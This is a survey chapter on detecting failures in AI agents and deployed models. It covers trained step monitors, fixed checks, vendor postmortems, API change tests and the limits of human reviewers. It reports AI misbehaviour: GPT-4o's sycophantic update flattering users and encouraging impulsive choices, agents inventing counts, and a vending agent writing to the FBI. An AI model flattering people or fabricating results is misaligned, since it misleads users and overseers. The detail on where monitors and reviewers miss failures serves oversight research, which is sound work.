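The test set contained 163 failed and 169 successful runs. AgentForesight raised 129 alarms, of which 97 named exactly the right step. That is 60% of the failures and 75% of the alarms, and the harmonic mean of the two, 66.4%, is the score in this table:

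| Monitor | Exact-step score | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 66.4% | 2.4% |
| Same base model, ordinary training on the same labels | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Same base model, untrained | 21.1% | 46.2% |

The general-purpose models were given only a prompt, and stronger ones have appeared since. Ordinary training on the labelled runs (second row) accounts for most of the gain in finding the right step, while the two-stage method mainly reduces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

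The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 2.4% in real use. The researchers removed successful runs that contained a tool error or a step that strayed from the goal, but working agents often make such mistakes and recover. Three of the four false alarms came from such a recovery, in which a checking agent rejected a correct answer and then corrected itself.

On Who&When, the older benchmark of failed runs, AgentForesight has a reported accuracy of 57.7% in naming the decisive step, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, so Zhang and colleagues appear to have counted only the runs in which each model raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of decisive steps, but AgentForesight raised fewer alarms at the wrong step.

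### Learning from final outcomes

Marking the decisive step in a thousand runs takes a lot of work, whereas many organisations already record whether each run succeeded. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor on these outcomes alone. They first choose a horizon H, such as three steps. Step t of a run with T steps then counts as risky if

the run failed and T − t ≤ H

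In a failed run of 20 steps with a horizon of H = 3, only steps 17 to 20 count as risky, even if the agent made the fatal mistake at step 5. The monitor therefore learns to recognize the last steps before a failure rather than the step where the failure began. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as risky.

To score a step, the monitor first sorts the step's contents into fields such as the tool, its arguments and the result, then converts the text into weighted word counts. A small network uses these counts to classify the step into 16 or 32 learned types of event. A second network keeps a running summary of the events and updates the risk after each one. The monitor does not call a language model while the agent works.

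Huang and colleagues used 62,227 runs from four benchmarks and set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. In the table, "run left" is the average share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark and average run length | Caught, H = 3 | Run left, H = 3 | Caught, no limit | Run left, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
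| WebArena (websites), 9 steps | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service), 16 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks), 32 steps | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line), 37 steps | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

On WebArena, the short horizon gives less than half a step of warning on average, which is too little to be useful. On TerminalBench, the unlimited horizon gives about 23 steps. The actual false alarm rates were between 7% and 13%.

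A method with a high detection rate can still raise its alarms late. One older method, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. PrefixGuard was also better at ranking risky steps above safe ones than every other method in the comparison, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of 200 histories.

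The very early alarms may occur because the monitor has learned which tasks agents usually fail. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, with hundreds of runs each. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Such an alarm could help an operator decide whether to give the task to a person, but it does not show that a failure has begun. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured performance on new tasks and agents.

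They also condensed the monitor into a chart with a small number of states, so that an operator can see where a failed run diverged from a successful one. In one example, a customer couldn't send picture messages. The monitor raised an alarm at step 13 of 20, and the agent kept repeating repairs but never switched the phone from 2G to a faster network. When they combined the chart with five written rules for an online shop, they found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A monitor trained only on outcomes learns to treat such runs as good.

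### Learning only from healthy runs

A newly deployed agent may not have failed often enough to provide examples for training a monitor. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) needs only successful runs. It records what an outside observer can see at each step, including the text, the tool used, the length of the output and any error. A small network trained on successful runs predicts the next step, and the size of its prediction error is called "surprise". The monitor keeps a running total of surprise using CUSUM, subtracting a fixed allowance at every step.

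The threshold is the level that only 5% of healthy runs exceed. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. A failure that causes a surprise of 1.5 at every step triggers the alarm at the third step, while one that causes a surprise of 0.8 triggers it at the tenth. The monitor can therefore detect a small change only if the run lasts long enough.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on research tasks and tasks with mock tools, and injected faults into many of them. Detection varied widely with the type of failure and between datasets:

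| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour but poor at detecting errors that affect only the content. Adding measurements of whether tool results fit the agent's queries raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. A wrong number that looks plausible remains undetectable without an outside source to compare it with.

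A language model used as a judge had different weaknesses from the monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 21 cases of a changed goal in one test but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted information had entered the agent's history. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-history cases on the same dataset, so using both could help.

The monitor also has to be refitted for each model. Dubey fitted it on healthy runs of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs. When refitted on healthy Llama runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore has no working monitor until they have collected healthy runs from the new model and refitted the monitor on them.

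### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

Dubey also tested the monitor on failures that nobody had injected, and it did badly. Thirty runs with a high randomness setting produced 11 failures. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it gave an answer its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to give failures lower suspicion scores than successes. Even after it was refitted on healthy runs with the same randomness setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

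Eleven failures are too few for precise estimates, but the result has a plausible explanation. An injected fault usually adds something to a run, such as a loop or an error message. Most of the natural failures left something out, as did most of those in SILENT-Bench, and a missing step may cause no surprise. A simple rule that flags a run if its last step is empty or only a tool call caught all seven runs without an answer, with no false alarms.

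AgentForesight's scores suggest a similar gap between artificial and natural failures. All of its programming failures and most of its mathematics failures are artificial, and the exact-step scores for those tasks are 79% and 77%. About two thirds of its web research failures are natural, and the score is 49%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the origin of the errors may explain only part of the gap.

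Natural errors can be harder to detect than artificial ones, as two examples from the data show. In the artificial failure, a program passes all its tests, but the next step is rewritten to describe it as still having unresolved problems. A monitor only has to compare that step with the one before. In the natural failure, a search agent is asked where a certain hotel is and answers with the hotel's name. Everything it found is true, so the monitor has to compare the answer with the exact wording of the question.

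PrefixGuard avoids this problem because its benchmark runs contain only the agents' own failures. Injected errors are still useful for measuring detection delay, but detection rates based on them are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

### Fixed checks

Some of Dubey's best results came from simple checks that require no training. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results that the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. On the same runs, they compared with the trained monitor as follows:

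| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing totals and confirming required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Surprise monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. There were no false alarms on 64 successful runs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. Without any changes, the checks also caught all 110 of Llama 3.1 8B's failures.

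Such checks are possible only where someone can specify part of what a correct run must contain, such as the total when an agent adds up prices. A market analysis has no such total to recompute. For the vending machine, a useful check would confirm that the goods are in storage before the agent tries to restock.

Most of these checks also come late, because a total can be recomputed only after the agent has stated it. The alarm can still come in time if the system withholds the answer until the check is complete. Another check works during the run by testing whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases of corrupted history. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of onset.

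### How much time the alarms leave

Many agent failures end quickly. Dubey tested the surprise monitor on AgentForesight's collection of runs and found that 61% of the failures ended within three steps of onset, while only 7% lasted nine steps or more. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but when false alarms were limited to 5%, it detected just 4.8% of the failures. It caught none of those that ended within three steps and 51% of those that lasted at least nine.

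AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of the 163 failures in its own test set, with a median delay of one step after the decisive step. The alarm came before the decisive step in three cases, immediately after it in 50, one step later in 44 and later still in 28. If a failure lasts three steps, a delay of one step leaves two steps to act. AgentForesight had trained on similar runs from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over Dubey's monitor.

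When a single action can do lasting damage, even a one-step delay is too long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an immediate alarm that named the right step in 41% of all failures, compared with 29% for AgentForesight, but it also interrupted 43% of successful runs. An immediate alarm still stops only the next step, so if the decisive step is itself a payment, a monitor has to check the agent's request before the payment system carries it out.

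| Design | What it learns from | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | Runs with the decisive step marked | A median of one step after the decisive step |
| PrefixGuard | Final outcomes | With 4% to 62% of the run left on average, depending on the task and horizon |
| Surprise monitor | Healthy runs | After several unusual steps |
| Fixed checks | Nothing, but someone must write the rules | When a tool result arrives or the agent gives its answer |

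If the agent has to wait for each check to finish, speed matters too. The surprise monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, AgentForesight about one second on a powerful graphics processor, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 26 seconds. Over a run of 12 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would add about five minutes.

Longer tasks leave time for slower detection methods. In the study of 95 failed runs, 67% of the run typically passed between the first error and the visible failure, and the vending machine agent still had well over a hundred messages to go before it wrote to the FBI. A monitor that needs ten steps would be fast enough there, as long as the early emails did no harm.

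### Going back and trying again

An alarm during a run makes it possible to return to an earlier step and continue from there. Dubey tested this on 55 runs with wrong answers that the fixed checks had flagged. Each time, the system went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent tried again with one of several kinds of help:

| Help given to the agent | Runs recovered |
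|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check and the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

The 16% in the first row measures how often another attempt succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check recovered far more runs, and this was the only improvement that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent more detail did not help further, although 26 of the 55 detailed hints contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It made no correct run fail, because the checks had raised no false alarms.

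Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their 163 failed test runs. They cut each run off before the step the monitor flagged and gave the responsible agent the monitor's diagnosis. With AgentForesight, 66% of the runs then succeeded, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 44% for GPT-4.1. The experiment had no comparison group that retried without a diagnosis, so luck may account for some of these recoveries. It also included only failed runs, which favours monitors that raise many false alarms, because the results don't reflect any harm from interrupting good runs.

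Retrying does little when the fault lies outside the agent. In a small test of 25 runs with injected faults, Dubey found that a retry fixed four of the five cases in which the agent had strayed from its goal. A broken tool returned the same bad result when retried, so the system did better to stop the run and hand the problem to a person. When an agent was caught in a loop, the alarm ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

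## Failures that arrive with an update or a server fault

One change to a language model's weights, instructions, settings or servers can make it worse for millions of people at once. The company running the model records when each change goes live, so its engineers can often tell which day a failure began. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several such failures, although outsiders can check only parts of these accounts.

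### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

**Misrouted requests.** On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

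**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

On 25 or 26 August, Anthropic released new code for choosing the next token and removed a December 2024 workaround that seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

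Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Engineers fixed the corrupted output on 2 September. On 4 September they fixed the misrouting and removed the faulty token code from one model, and on 12 September they removed it from another. That same day, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified all the causes.

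Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

An average score can hide a fault like the misrouting. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls to 79.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 0.05 significance level, engineers would need about 250,000 questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, as at the peak, they would need about 700 each time. If they tested each type of server separately, they would need only about 20 questions per type.

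Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

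OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the company's response. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

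The first warning came before the release, when some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor way to detect it because people often like flattery. A larger trial that relied on the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

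OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its release tests and planned to test some updates with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good.

### Seven weeks of trouble with Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces users' complaints to three separate changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that other companies' software uses to access the models.

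On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The program had worked as specified, so this was a failure only because users considered it one, and Anthropic came to agree.

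On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

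On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the word limits on 20 April.

Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions that these problems affected. Each problem affected different users at different times, so together they looked like general inconsistency. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 of the session files in which Claude Code records its work. Across 234,760 tool calls, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms largely match.

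Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the instructions. Changes that might make the model less capable will also reach users more gradually.

### How long the failures lasted

| Failure | Began | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
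| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: lost tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | about 10 and 18 |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

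The last column combines detection delay and response time, because most of the accounts don't say exactly when the company recognised each problem. For GPT-4o, detection took about three days and the response about two. The fix for the misrouting didn't reach all of Anthropic's own services until 16 September. The quickest repair was to the length limits, and it came while engineers were already looking for the cause of earlier complaints.

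Complaints can also rise without one clear cause. In autumn 2025, users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team at OpenAI investigated for a week and found several small problems but no single large one. These included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a fault that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, which was happening more often.

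OpenAI's investigation may have missed a fault. The developer johnzfitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a release on 1 October introduced a fault in code that runs when the program starts. The developer reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release and more than two months after OpenAI published its findings.

### Testing a service from outside

Users can't inspect a model on a company's servers, but they can send it the same prompts repeatedly and test whether the distribution of answers has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for comparing two samples. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token or character.

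Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two new answers, while an old answer and a new one match at 17. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. As before, the threshold comes from random splits of the pooled answers.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computation. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The size of the difference in answers was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming tasks.

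Hourly checks with this method would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because a server processes each request together with other people's. The method therefore averages several readings per token and computes

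S = average over tokens of |old average log probability − new average log probability|

If the values for three tokens move from −0.4, −1.9 and −2.8 to −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0, S is the average absolute change, (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, some only slightly different from the originals. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

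| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

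*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always give its most probable token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny differences in computation decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two appears from then on.

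The monitor requests three answers to each of five such prompts. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to one prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time. The answers agree within all five sets by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks, so this result is strong evidence of a change. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that uses only the text of answers, a version of Gao and colleagues' test, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67.

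The researchers then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

These tests would have done little to reveal the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI. When the misrouting began, an hourly test request would have reached a wrong server only about once in five days. The Claude Code changes did not affect the interface these tests use, and old reasoning was deleted only in resumed sessions. A test of GPT-4o might have shown that the model had changed, but not that it had become sycophantic.

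Passing a test also proves little about how a model responds to prompts outside the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass doesn't prove a service is genuine. The study therefore combined the test with another method that identifies which known model a service most resembles.

### Had GPT-4 got worse?

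A 2023 dispute shows how a model's answers can change without the model losing ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes". In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only their usual guess had changed.

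The Stanford and Berkeley researchers then added 500 non-primes to their test. The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This suggested that the March version had some real ability, but the new numbers were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had used. About two thirds of the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers "not prime" and all others "prime" would score about 84% on the revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, so the last digit was no help in their test.

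The 84% is therefore weak evidence that the March version could test for primes. The researchers checked eight of its answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model typically listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

Both sides agree that the behaviour changed. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Such a change can break software that depends on the old behaviour, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. To tell whether the model's ability also declined, testers need to use questions with a balanced mix of correct answers and ask them in several ways.

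### Staged release and tests on live traffic

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and expands the release if nothing looks wrong. Engineers call the first group a canary. A *soak period* is the minimum time a version must spend at one stage before it can reach more users.

The main benefit of a gradual rollout is that fewer people are exposed while the company looks for problems. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to everyone within about a day and recognised the problem two days later. If the company had kept the update at 5% of users for a week and noticed the same signs, it could have spared the other 95%. But its earlier small trial had given misleading results, so more time would have helped only with a better measure of the model's behaviour.

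A staged release can also miss failures that occur only under particular conditions. Claude Code deleted old reasoning only after an hour's break, so a trial in which people always started new sessions would never have triggered the fault. A separate change to the servers made the misrouting severe more than three weeks after it began, which no trial of the original change could have predicted.

Continuous tests on live systems can catch later changes of this kind. The company sends questions with known answers through the same servers as customers' requests and compares the scores over time, using a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks. If it records which server, chip and software version handled each question, it can spot a fault on one type of machine that the average score would hide. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI similarly tested each type of hardware and removed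 the older machines that did slightly worse.

Test questions still miss problems that nobody thought to test for and problems that arise only in long or interrupted sessions. Companies can fill some of these gaps by measuring real conversations, within the limits of their privacy rules. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how models started to mention goblins and gremlins too often, partly because a reward used in training favoured such words. The company tracked how often live answers mentioned the creatures, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired a "Nerdy" personality in March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward from training, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the root cause, and mentions of goblins became more common again.

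## From an alarm to prevented harm

An alarm has no effect until a person or an automated system treats it as real, works out what is wrong and acts. The first step is often difficult because failures are usually rare, which makes most alarms false.

### Ninety real alarms out of 585

Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 runs and 1% of them fail. A monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy runs:

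| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. If staff need ten minutes to check each one, they spend more than an hour for every failure they find. Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

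A second monitor that checks only the flagged runs can also raise that share. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 81 of the 90 failures and only about 25 of the 495 healthy runs. Two monitors that read the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

False alarms also wear out the people who check them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) considers coding agents that ask a person for approval before risky actions. It argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve automatically, so asking more often can be less safe. Suppose a reviewer who faces all 585 alarms recognises 60% of the real failures and so stops 54. A stricter threshold might catch only 75 failures but flag just 99 healthy runs, leaving 174 alarms to check. If the reviewer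 then recognises 90% of the real failures, they stop about 67, so the stricter monitor prevents more harm even though it misses more failures. These recognition rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure them.

### What people miss when they check

Even attentive reviewers can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents doing programming work, some of which contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. An operator therefore can't tell whether a review was good enough from the reviewer's confidence or the number of checks.

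Better displays have improved people's speed at finding errors more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies. Participants who saw a long list of an agent's steps with summaries in between missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

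These results may not carry over fully to daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the evidence on oversight comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks. But many organisations depend on reviewers. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

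The amount of review a system needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite another study of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 tasks, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several ways to keep reviewers effective. Organisations can rotate them between tasks and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing a large share of the real ones too, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot.

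### A time budget in days

When labels arrive late, waiting for evidence can take up nearly all of the delay between a failure and its fix. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a day and its error rate rises from 5% to 10%, adding 50 errors a day. Labels arrive after 14 days, and CUSUM then needs about 450 labelled cases, a little under half a day's worth, to detect the rise. Engineers take another day to find the cause and half a day to restore an older version.

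| Stage | Days | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first labels | 14 | 700 |
| Collecting enough labels for an alarm | 0.45 | 22 |
| Finding the cause | 1 | 50 |
| Restoring the older version | 0.5 | 25 |
| Total | about 16 | about 800 |

A test twice as fast would prevent only 11 of these errors, while getting some labels sooner would prevent about 500. If an expert labelled 100 randomly chosen predictions a day, on the day the model made them, the test would have its 450 cases after four and a half days, and the alarm would come ten days earlier. The remaining wait would then depend mainly on the number of labels, and labelling 200 predictions a day would halve it. This works only for labels that an expert can supply immediately.

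### A time budget in seconds

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The table combines the NTSB's findings with details from *Blind Spot*, an account of the same investigation.

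| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down, away from the road |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It reclassified her several times, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her, treating her as stationary |
| 1.2 | It determined that a collision was imminent |
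| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The changing labels mattered because each carried an assumption about movement. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. When it classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. Each time the label changed, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not recognise that she was crossing.

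The repeated changes in classification could themselves have served as an alarm. A system that keeps changing its classification of the object ahead has a reason to slow down before it has identified it, and Uber's system had more than four seconds to do so. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car probably could not have avoided the collision. At about 40 miles per hour, it would travel some 21 metres in that time, but braking hard to a stop on a dry road would take about 23 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes engaged. Hard braking could still have made the impact much slower. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead. According to Rappler, the system held back extreme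 braking and steering to avoid erratic behaviour. This limit was meant to reduce the harm from false alarms, but it also applied when the alarm was real.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which left the operator no realistic chance to react and stop the car. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator, who could have seen the pedestrian without any alert, would probably have had enough time. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The board called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings of operators' behavior. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

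### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, so the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it on.

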